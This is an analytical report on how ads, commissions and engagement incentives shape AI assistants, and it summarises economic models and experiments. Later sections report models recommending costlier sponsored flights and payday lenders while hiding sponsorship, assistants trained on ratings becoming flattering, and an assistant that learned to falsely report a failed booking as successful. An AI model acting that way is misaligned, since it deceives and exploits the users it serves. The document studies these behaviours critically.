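User-held memory can also concentrate data. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) considers people who combine their data from many platforms and give it to a single AI provider. That provider could end up knowing more about them than any one platform did. The paper's long-term answer is to run the model on the user's own device and use the cloud only as a fallback. When the model runs in the cloud, users control what they send next, but a company that has already received their data may have kept a copy.

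The security risk grows with the value of the file. A thief who opens the hub gets everything, not just what the woman told one assistant. A false entry saying that she prefers a certain lender would also spread to every assistant that reads the hub. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* warns that software asking for data may be impersonating a legitimate service, and DTI runs a registry that vets companies before they receive transfers. The registry helps against impostors but not against someone who takes her phone. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) calls a portable profile "a portable dossier" and warns that a readable chat archive on someone's phone could count against them at a checkpoint in a conflict zone.

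Moving less data reduces all of these risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, has built Selective Memory, a tool that reads a ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's own device. It flags possibly sensitive conversations using keywords and patterns, and the user decides which to keep and what to black out before uploading the rest. For now, she has to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, so few people are likely to filter their archives this way unless AI companies build a similar tool into their import screens. She would also have to judge what the next assistant will need. She might easily leave out an email to her manager, for example, and with it the only reason she gave for borrowing less.

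## When is it profitable to serve users' reflective interests?

If the woman with the car loan stays with her assistant because it has her record, the company has longer to earn money from her. But that doesn't determine whether it earns more by helping with her CV for ten minutes or by sympathizing for an hour. Even a company that wants to give her the more useful conversation has to find out which one that is, and it mostly sees how long each conversation lasts.

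### Why longer use can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

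Their mathematical model splits a person scrolling through posts or videos into two decision makers. System 1 reacts impulsively to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the person really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After that, whenever an item appeals to system 1, the person moves on to the next item without thinking. System 2 can stop the scrolling only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

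While system 2 is interested, each item has an average value *v*, and looking at it uses up time worth *W*. After each item, system 2 wants more with probability *q*. The probability that an item appeals to system 1 is *p*, which the researchers call "moreishness". System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. System 1 then prolongs the session by another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which bring no value and still cost time. This gives:

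Average length of a session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average value of a session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 3 and *W* is 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

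A session of four items can be worth 8 or 2 to the user, and a platform that measures only session length can't tell which. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, sessions grow to six items while their value to the user falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user's reflective judgment (system 2) leads them to stop opening the app altogether, just after sessions were at their longest.

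Use can also rise because a product takes longer than necessary, even when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. An assistant could do the same by spreading a loan calculation over six replies. But longer use is often a good sign, and moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case some of it makes the user better off.

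The platform in this model wants its users to be happy and fails only because it misreads their behavior, so the problem does not depend on greed. But the model is about feeds, and a conversation is different because the user steers it. The model also assumes that system 2 can predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who repeatedly expects a short chat and loses an hour might not quit when the value reaches zero.

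Companies can get better evidence than session length by asking people how they feel about the time they just spent and checking whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. They can also count how many people come back, since longer sessions with fewer returning users suggest moreish content. Break reminders can help too, because people who leave as soon as one appears had probably been staying on impulse.

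### What a user model adds

A persistent user model can contain direct evidence of what a user wants on reflection. The woman may have told her assistant that she is saving for a house, or complained one morning that she had wasted the previous evening chatting. The assistant can also ask her about her goals, whereas a video feed has to infer them from what she watches.

The same record can show when a user's system 1 is in control. If she tends to buy things late at night after bad days at work, an assistant could suggest that she wait until morning, or it could make its offer at 11 PM because she is more likely to buy then.

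*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that knows which products look better than they are, a property the paper calls "glossiness". Users learn the true quality slowly. The platform's knowledge helps them if the gloss wears off quickly and harms them if it lasts. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a plain-language account published by Brookings, traces both results to the same information advantage. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi says platforms can predict the forces behind impulse buying and "may use them for gain".

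By this reasoning, a bad restaurant tip is a minor risk, because the user finds out the same evening. But a car loan with low monthly payments can look like a bargain for years before she adds up what it cost her. The platform can also do more harm when it has more products to choose from, as it does with a personal agent that shops across the whole web.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can choose between two designs for its assistant. People use design A for 10 hours a month, and 95% of them stay each month. Design B prolongs conversations, so people use it for 15 hours a month, but only 92% stay. An hour of use costs the company $0.20 in computing. If a share *r* of users stays each month, the average user stays for 1/(1 − *r*) months, which is 20 months for A and 12.5 for B.

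The company can charge $20 a month, or offer the assistant for free and earn $0.50 an hour from ads. All these figures are invented. The table shows what the company earns from an average user after paying for computing, and adds two cases in which B keeps more of its users:

| Design | Average months of use | Total profit with a $20 subscription | Total profit with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 95% stay | 20 | $360 | $60 |
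| B, 92% stay | 12.5 | $212.50 | $56.25 |
| B, 94% stay because of stored memory | 16.7 | $283 | $75 |
| B, 96% stay out of habit | 25 | $425 | $112.50 |

At first, A is more profitable under both business models because B's users leave too soon, even though they see 50% more ads each month. If stored memory raises B's retention to 94%, B becomes more profitable than A with ads but remains less profitable with subscriptions. If habit raises it to 96%, B becomes more profitable with subscriptions too.

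B becomes the better choice for an ad-funded company once it keeps more than 92.5% of its users each month, and for a subscription company at about 95.3%. The business model affects the choice only between these two rates. Both companies would choose A at lower rates and B at higher ones.

A subscription protects users only if they stay for reasons they would endorse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model they always do, because system 2 decides whether to return. But a subscriber may also stay because she would lose her record if she left, or because she opens the app without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a similar problem with videos embedded in other services, which people see without having decided to visit the platform. A personal agent that messages the woman at 10 PM also reaches her without system 2 having decided to start a conversation.

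Memory can also make the better design more profitable. If it raised A's retention from 95% to 96%, A would earn $75 with ads, as much as B does at 94%. The company would then have no financial reason to prolong conversations, unless B's retention also rose.

The result also depends on how much a company values future profit. The table counts a dollar earned in two years as equal to a dollar earned today. If the company values each month's profit 2% less than the previous month's, the original B beats A with ads, by about $46 to $43. With subscriptions, A still wins easily. A company that needs cash soon therefore has more reason to prolong conversations. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI projected $115 billion in capital spending by 2029, which it has to finance.

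### Clicks, commissions and flat fees

The example assumes that every extra hour brings in more ad money, but OpenAI said in August 2026 that most of its ad campaigns use bids per click or per outcome. If B's five extra hours produced no more clicks, B would bring in $5 a month from ads, the same as A, while costing more to run. It would earn $25 per user compared with A's $60, and would still earn less than A even if 96% of its users stayed. For a company paid this way, an hour spent sympathizing with the woman is a poor investment unless what she says helps it choose an ad she later clicks on.

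A company that earns commissions has a reason to make users spend more. It has no reason to waste their time, since an agent that finishes the job in two minutes saves the company computing costs. At a commission of 2%, the company earns $600 if the woman buys a $30,000 car and $400 if she takes the advice to borrow less and buys one for $20,000. Returns discourage overselling somewhat if the company has to give back the commission, but they work better for shoes than for a car, and people keep many things they wish they hadn't bought.

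Flat fees make heavy use expensive for the company. In the example, someone who uses the assistant for 100 hours a month costs as much in computing as she pays. The company therefore gains by ending conversations early, which is good for someone chatting out of habit but bad for someone who needs a long, careful answer. Its most profitable customer pays $20 and rarely opens the app. She may value having it available, or she may have forgotten to cancel.

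*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models this choice by letting companies make a service more addictive at the expense of its quality. Companies that charge a flat price and earn nothing from attention make their services as little addictive as possible. Even so, consumers are sometimes better off when companies compete for attention instead. Someone who turns down one service can spend the time on the others, so each company has to offer her more to get her to join.

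### Who gains when an assistant adds ads

Many companies combine ads and subscriptions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models how this affects different users. In the model, a company without competitors commits to a set of plans, which can differ in response quality, amount of advertising and price. Better responses need more computing, and each further improvement costs the company more than the last. Users differ in how much they value quality, and each picks the plan that is best for them, or none.

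In this model, ads make the assistant less useful, either because sponsors may influence its answers or because users withhold details they don't want advertisers to benefit from. But better answers make ads more valuable, for example because a capable assistant understands more precisely what someone wants to buy.

Without ads, the company offers nothing useful to people who would pay little, because a good cheap plan would tempt other customers away from the expensive one. With ads, it can earn money from these people, and it gives some of them a useful service. It also makes its middle plans worse than they would be without ads. This leaves premium subscribers with a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

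The formulas give the following result for one set of values that the researchers use as an illustration:

| Share of users, starting with those who value quality least | What they get when the company adds ads | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | No useful service | No change |
| 42% | Useful service with the maximum amount of ads | Better off |
| 18% | Lower quality with some ads | Worse off |
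| 15% | The same ad-free service at a higher price | Worse off |

Limiting ads can help users more than banning them. In an example where ads are very harmful, capping them at 78% of the maximum gives users about 18% more total benefit than a ban and 55% more than unlimited ads. But if some people still get no useful service, lowering the cap slightly from the maximum makes users as a group worse off, because the company has less reason to improve the plans that ads pay for. Cheaper computing leads the company to offer better answers with fewer ads. Its ad revenue can still grow, because each remaining ad is worth more.

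These results support the claim that ads can widen access. They provide little evidence about manipulation, because everyone in the model knows what is good for them and chooses accordingly. The model also leaves out habit and competitors' prices, and the researchers chose its parameter values to illustrate the mechanism, so the percentages are not estimates for ChatGPT.

The result changes if some people trust ads too much. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) includes naive users who underestimate how often an ad makes a product look right for them when it isn't. The platform shows these users many ads, and they buy too much. Their extra demand raises the product's price, which also hurts careful buyers. Both groups are worse off than they would be with subscriptions, and competition between platforms does not fully solve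 the problem.

Evidence from Facebook is more favorable to advertising. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American users install a browser extension that hid most ads for some of them. Hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%. For other users, the extension replaced targeted ads with ads meant for someone else, which reduced their time on the site by 13% in the long run. In simulations based on these results, ads left users better off than a subscription would, because people are much more sensitive to prices than to ads.

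Those simulations infer what users value largely from their behavior, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues warn against. They also hold the quality of Facebook's content constant, so they leave out any harm from content that the company selects to keep people scrolling. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used a measure closer to a considered judgment. They asked how much money people would want for giving up Facebook for a month, and the median was about $32. With 53,166 participants, they found no significant difference between users who saw ads and users who had seen none, and could rule out that ads lowered the median by more than 10%.

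So ordinary ads beside a feed don't seem to bother people much, but neither experiment tested ads based on what people had confided to an assistant.

### Hitzig's case against ads in ChatGPT

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher, left OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the day it began testing ads. She had spent two years there helping shape how the company built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

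Hitzig accepts that ads can help pay for an expensive technology, and she does not consider them immoral. But people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she worries that advertising based on this material could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its rules but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the ad business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules".

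Hitzig's main evidence is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. She blames an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

Her claim about why people confided in ChatGPT is plausible but hard to test. People also typed their symptoms into Google for years while it showed them ads. Her comparison with Facebook is stronger when it concerns the companies' promises than when it concerns their incentives. Google's weaker promise about Gmail and Photos is a second example of a company changing its rules on personal data and ads. Advertising brings in more than 97% of Meta's revenue, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, but OpenAI still earns far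 more from subscriptions and business customers. It could lose those subscribers and customers by abusing people's trust. Her argument becomes stronger as advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue grows.

### OpenAI's case for ads

Fidji Simo, who announced the ads for OpenAI in January 2026, argued that access to advanced AI will determine whether it expands opportunity or deepens divides. Ads would let more people use ChatGPT for free or with fewer limits. She promised that ads would not influence answers, that OpenAI would always offer a way to avoid them, and that it would put trust ahead of revenue. She wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

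Ji and colleagues provide theoretical support for the access argument, and Hitzig makes a similar point when she notes that the top subscriptions cost $200 or more a month. But free access doesn't necessarily depend on ads. ChatGPT had a free version for more than three years before it had ads, and at their August rate the ads paid for only a small part of OpenAI's computing. Investors and paying customers covered the rest, though they may not do so forever. Even if OpenAI needs the ad money, it can show an ad for a car loan below a question about car loans without using its memory that the woman fears losing her job.

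A company could keep the promise about time spent by ignoring the length of conversations, and still try to maximize the number of people who come back every day. In the worked example, it would then choose B whenever habit kept more people coming back than usefulness did.

The rule against ads near sensitive topics is also hard to apply. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how ChatGPT could reliably recognize such topics among the billions of personal questions people ask. For example, a question about a car loan looks harmless unless the system knows why the user is worried about the payments.

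### Do trust and competition protect users?

A common reply to Hitzig is that users will leave a company that loses their trust. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. In its model, a company gives up some ad revenue now because answers without ads bring users back and lead more of them to subscribe later. The more the company cares about the future and the more a subscriber is worth, the fewer ads it shows. Perplexity decided to phase out ads because its executives feared losing users' trust, which fits this prediction.

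The risk of losing users' trust restrains a company only if users notice when it abuses that trust. Users can see an ad, but they can't tell whether a memory about their job determined which ad they got, or whether an hour of sympathy from the assistant was for their benefit. OpenAI said in August that its measures of trust had "remained strong" while it expanded its ads, but it didn't publish those measures. Even if they are accurate, they don't show whether people are right to trust ChatGPT, and the users who still tell it everything are the most at risk from manipulation.

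Some users may respond to ads by telling the assistant less. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization if the assistant had ads. If they acted on this, the company would lose information that improves both its answers and its ads, which gives it a reason to limit advertising. But people often say they care about privacy and then don't change their behavior.

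Users also have to be willing to leave. In the Facebook experiment, neither removing ads nor making them less relevant had much effect on how long people spent on competing sites. This suggests that a company can show considerably more ads before it loses many users to rivals. People may switch between assistants more readily, since many already use several, but having to leave behind the record an assistant keeps of them discourages switching.

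Competition also has to reward companies for serving users' reflective interests. Ichihashi and Kim find that competition can make services worse when people have little attention to spare. If the woman's free time is already full, a company can get more of it only by taking it from a rival, and one way to do that is to make its service more addictive. When people have attention to spare, competition makes services less addictive. An assistant competes partly with feeds and games for free time, and partly with other assistants to get tasks done, where addictiveness is of little use.

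Even a visible improvement can be misleading, because it may be a response to a rival's product getting worse. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a case in which a competitor of Instagram switches to extremely addictive content, and Instagram may respond by showing its users fewer ads.

### Hitzig's alternatives

Hitzig rejects the choice between ads that exploit people and subscriptions that only some can afford. One of her proposals is to allow ads but give a board binding power over which conversations a company may use to target them. The board would include independent experts and representatives of users. She points to German companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen, where the law gives workers up to half the seats on supervisory boards. A board could forbid the company from using the woman's job worries to target ads, even if that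 would be profitable. The board would have more trouble judging whether a new version of the assistant prolongs conversations for good reasons.

She also suggests placing users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health data there and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. Case-by-case decisions work for an occasional study, but an assistant uses personal data many times a day, so members would have to set general rules and rely on the cooperative to enforce them.

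Her third proposal is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work once done by employees. The money would fund free or cheap access for everyone else, much as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for affordable service in rural areas. A company that introduced the surcharge on its own could lose business customers to cheaper rivals, so the law would probably have to impose it on all AI companies, as it does on the carriers. The effect on design would depend on how the fund paid out. If it paid the company $0.50 for each hour of free use, it would create the same incentives as the ads in the worked example. If it paid a fixed $5 a month for each free user, design A would earn $60 per user and design B $25.

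## Do ads and commissions change what the assistant recommends?

An assistant can answer a user's question about a car loan in two minutes and still give advice that suits a lender better than it suits the user. How easily that can happen depends on where in the process the company lets the lender influence the advice.

### Beside the answer, inside it, or at the checkout

A company can show a labeled ad alongside the answer. For example, the assistant tells the woman to borrow no more than $12,000, and a sponsored card underneath offers her a loan. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot keep ads separate from the answer. Google shows ads above and below its AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries on its search page), and in some markets inside them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google picks these ads with the auction it already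 uses for search.

A company can also put a sponsored product in the answer itself, so that the assistant recommends borrowing $12,000 and names whichever lender has paid. Researchers have built chatbots that do this, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not describe their ads as working this way. The closest commercial example is xAI's August 2025 plan to let advertisers pay to appear in Grok's suggestions.

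If an agent buys things for the user, its maker can earn a fee on the sale. Meta plans such a fee for Muse, which already makes purchases, and OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT in 2025. A user who asks an agent to find and order a car may never see the cars it didn't choose.

In September 2026, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents. People start a chat with one by clicking on an ad, as OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains. Users shouldn't expect neutral advice from a lender's agent, but they would meet it in the same app where they get neutral advice.

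### How OpenAI picks an ad

An October 21, 2026, post on OpenAI's *Engineering* page covers how the company built its ad system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps.

Software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, the lists of numbers that assistants also use to search memories. For the woman's question, a query might be "car loan on a modest salary". The software then looks for ads with similar embeddings, using an index that finds close matches without checking every ad. Advertisers can't see the queries, and OpenAI has no plans to give them reports on individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

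A language model that OpenAI has trained for this job also reads the chat and nominates ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model interprets what the user wants over several messages. If the woman follows her question with "What if I lose my job?", the model could nominate different lenders than it would have after her first message.

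The system then checks whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. An auction, not the language model, determines which ad appears and what it costs. OpenAI advises advertisers who pay per click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. A final check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

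The winning ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. OpenAI can also change an ad's headline, images, link or language to make it more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). So OpenAI's software may write part of the lender's ad that the woman sees, even though it keeps the lender out of the answer.

### What the separation rules out

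OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats the company's promise that ads won't influence answers. To back that promise, OpenAI runs its ad services, models and code separately from the system that writes answers. An outage on the ad side does not delay a reply. The model writing the answer has no information about which ad will appear, according to Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of an interview with OpenAI. A user who wants to discuss an ad can press a button that works like pasting a link into the chat.

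If the system works as described, a lender can't get a more favorable mention in the answer the woman gets by raising its bid. That rules out the most direct kind of bias, which is an advantage over including sponsors in the answers themselves.

It does not rule out bias that enters earlier, when the company trains the model. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of its next model and finds that people click on more ads after talking to the version that mentions more products. If it releases that version for this reason, ads have changed the answers, even though the ad system did not alter any of them. A model trained on such results might also learn to steer conversations toward certain topics, such as following a question about a car loan with an offer to discuss insurance, if insurers pay well for clicks. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

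Models can favor a company even without an advertiser. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested whose software kit coding agents choose when a program needs to call an AI model. Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's nearly every time. When the prompt said the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. This doesn't show that either company trained for the preference, since the agents may just be most familiar with their own makers' tools, but separating the ad system from the assistant would not remove the preference.

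The commercial pressure is also growing. When ads launched in February 2026, Battelle (2026) pointed out in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI had reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has since added several, including a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026). It has also cut ad prices and hired people from Meta, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. None of this breaks the promise about answers, but it gives more people at OpenAI a stake in how many ads users click.

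Outsiders could check part of the promise by putting the same questions to ChatGPT on a plan with ads and on one without. Systematic differences in the products it recommends would be a warning sign. But this comparison would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into a model used on both plans.

### How models handle a conflict of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company asks them to favor its sponsors. They set up a flight-booking assistant for a company that earns a commission from certain airlines. In the company's instructions, the researchers suggested that the model prioritize these airlines but didn't strictly require it. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and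 type of user, and chose the sponsors at random each time.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Companies have since replaced these models, so the ranking may have changed.

The models' recommendations also varied with how well off the user seemed. The researchers included details, such as the user's occupation, from which a model could infer this. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to disadvantaged users 49% of the time. An assistant with a persistent user model would have such clues in every conversation, although Wu and colleagues did not test memory. They worry that people may pretend to be richer or poorer to get better advice.

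To find out what drives these choices, the researchers gave the models exact figures for the user's wealth and the commission. They then fitted this formula to each model's recommendations:

Probability of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (*c* − *s*)/*w* + γ × *r* × *s*)

Here *c* is the price of the cheap flight, *s* the price of the sponsored one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor is α, and β and γ are the weights it puts on the user's extra cost and on the commission. If the flights cost $500 and $900, the extra $400 is 10% of the wealth of someone who has $4,000 but 1% for someone who has $40,000. At a 10% commission, the company earns $90 when either of them books the $900 flight.

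Almost all the models had a moderate or high general tendency to recommend the sponsor. Most also responded to the user's cost, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. A higher commission therefore didn't reliably lead to more recommendations, though some models already recommended the sponsor so often that there was little room for an increase.

Models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 21% of the time on average even when users had only enough money for the cheap one. When users couldn't afford either flight, the figure rose to 31%, although buying the sponsored ticket would have put them further into debt.

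In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of these conversations, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in nearly all of them. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But models that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't say it was sponsored 65% of the time on average, and left out its price 21% of the time.

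The case closest to the woman's involved payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's instructions were to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in no more than 1% of cases. But it mentioned a sponsored study service in a quarter of its answers to math problems it had already solved, which GPT-5.1 never did. A model's behavior in one kind of conflict therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

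### Whether this is evidence about companies

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the experiment mostly shows models following instructions, which is usually what people want. It also argues that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveler may gladly pay more for a better airline.

The first objection is right that the experiment does not show that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI has told its models to favor sponsors. The researchers wrote the instructions, so the results show only what these models will do if a company gives them such instructions. The results still matter because some models protected users much better than others under identical instructions, and because a company that wanted to favor sponsors could try it with just a few sentences of instructions.

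The objection about airlines is weaker. Because the researchers picked the sponsors at random, a preference for better airlines can't explain why so many models chose the sponsored flight. But it might explain why the models gave price less weight when the user was rich.

Instructions can also work in the user's favor, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite and recommended it more than 90% of the time. A company that tells its model to put users first would therefore have to test whether the instruction works. The role a company assigns to a model may also matter. Wadi and Ma examine "role-induced sponsorship bias" in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (September 2026), which is cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026).

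Users can counter the preference for sponsors by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments of Wu and colleagues on twelve models and came within four percentage points of their central result for GPT-3.5. It then added a request for a table, about twenty words (thirty tokens) long, to the user's message. The preference disappeared in every model tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

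This is encouraging for someone comparing flights, because a table puts the prices next to each other. It would help the woman less if she were desperate for money and the assistant suggested a payday lender. It also doesn't help much when she leaves a purchase to an agent, unless she asks to see the alternatives before it buys. Companies other than the agent's maker may also have an interest in the sale. *Ads for Agents* examines ads served through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects assistants to outside tools. An agent can pick up a sponsored suggestion from one of these tools even if its maker sells no ads.

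### Whether people notice ads inside answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that works personalized product ads into its answers. In their experiment, published in a journal in 2025, 179 people used a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabeled ads higher. After the researchers told them about the ads, participants found the ads manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

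A company that relied on ratings would have concluded that people like unlabeled ads. If it had told them they had been reading ads and asked again, it would have learned that they dislike them. The second answer is closer to what people want on reflection. The gap between ratings and reflective preferences is larger here than with a video that is hard to stop watching, because the viewer at least knows what she is watching.

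Participants who wanted to change their privacy settings asked the chatbot to change them instead of using the notice that disclosed the ads. Many people will therefore probably miss ad controls that a company puts behind a small label. ChatGPT's current ads are easier to tell apart from the answer, so the study is less informative about them than about what could happen if a company moved ads into the answer.

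### Auctions designed to protect the answer

A high bid shows that a lender expects to profit from the woman, not that its loan is good for her. Researchers who design auctions for ads inside answers have tried different ways to keep high bidders from spoiling the text.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) tries to match each ad to the right passage. In its example, an answer about a family trip to New York moves from sights to hotels to the budget, and a hotel ad is less disruptive in the hotel passage. The paper also warns that advertisers who bid on individual queries could learn what people have typed.

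*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes making ads compete with ordinary content, so that an irrelevant ad can lose to a passage nobody paid for. A reserve price, the minimum a winning advertiser must pay, protects the company's revenue. In simulations, this design improved answers most clearly when the available ads were a poor fit.

The paper measures the quality of a sponsored answer by how similar its meaning is to the answer the user would have received without ads. This catches an answer about car loans that drifts into an ad for tires, but it could miss a more serious problem. If the original answer recommends a credit union and the sponsored one recommends an expensive lender, the two texts may be nearly identical apart from the name, even though the borrower would pay more interest with the second lender.

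Economists often judge an auction by the welfare it produces, which *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025) defines as the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' benefit. Suppose a click is worth $5 to a lender, who pays $3 for it. The platform gets $3 and the lender is $2 better off, so welfare is $5. Raising the price to $4 would only move a dollar from the lender to the platform. Because this definition leaves out the user, welfare would still be $5 if she clicked and took out a loan that cost her $2,000 more than a better one.

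Her interests count only indirectly, because she is less likely to click on an ad that seems useless to her. That gives her some protection against irrelevant ads but little against attractive ads that are bad for her. OpenAI aims more broadly for its own auction to maximize value for both advertisers and users. It can do that without compromise only if the same ad is best for both. If the highest-bidding lender would charge the woman more than its rivals would, OpenAI has to decide how much her loss should count against the lender's gain, and it does not explain how on its help page for advertisers.

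## Have companies trained and designed assistants for engagement?

An assistant can drift away from what its users would want on reflection, even without advertisers. Companies use people's ratings and return visits to train models and to choose which version to release, and an assistant that pleases people in the moment tends to get both high ratings and return visits.

### How ratings and return visits shape a model

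After teaching a model to predict text and showing it examples of good answers, companies usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, software scores the answer, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'.

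Suppose the woman asks whether she should buy a $30,000 car. One version of the assistant congratulates her and works out the monthly payments, while another advises her to wait until her job is safe. She may well give the first answer a thumbs-up before she has made a single payment. If enough people rate answers this way, training on those ratings makes congratulations more common, although nobody at the company decided that the assistant should flatter people.

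Meta has tried this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used the heart emoji that people can attach to Meta AI's answers. It chose hearts partly because they correlate with user retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of answers 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often.

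The researchers trained one model to predict hearts, then used its predictions to train versions of a Llama chat model. All versions also learned from scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The answers became more "positive and bubbly", while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers trained too heavily for hearts, the model started adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart as they end a chat.

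Han and colleagues considered the small weight a healthy balance. Their experiment shows that Meta chose a training signal with retention in mind, but it doesn't show that the company made this training standard. Meta later pursued a similar bond through written rules, instructing Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user.

### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early warning about such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They worked mainly with a small Llama 3 model, now several generations old, and used other language models to play the users. In each of several rounds, the simulated users rated the assistant's answers and the researchers retrained it on those ratings.

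In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such weather.

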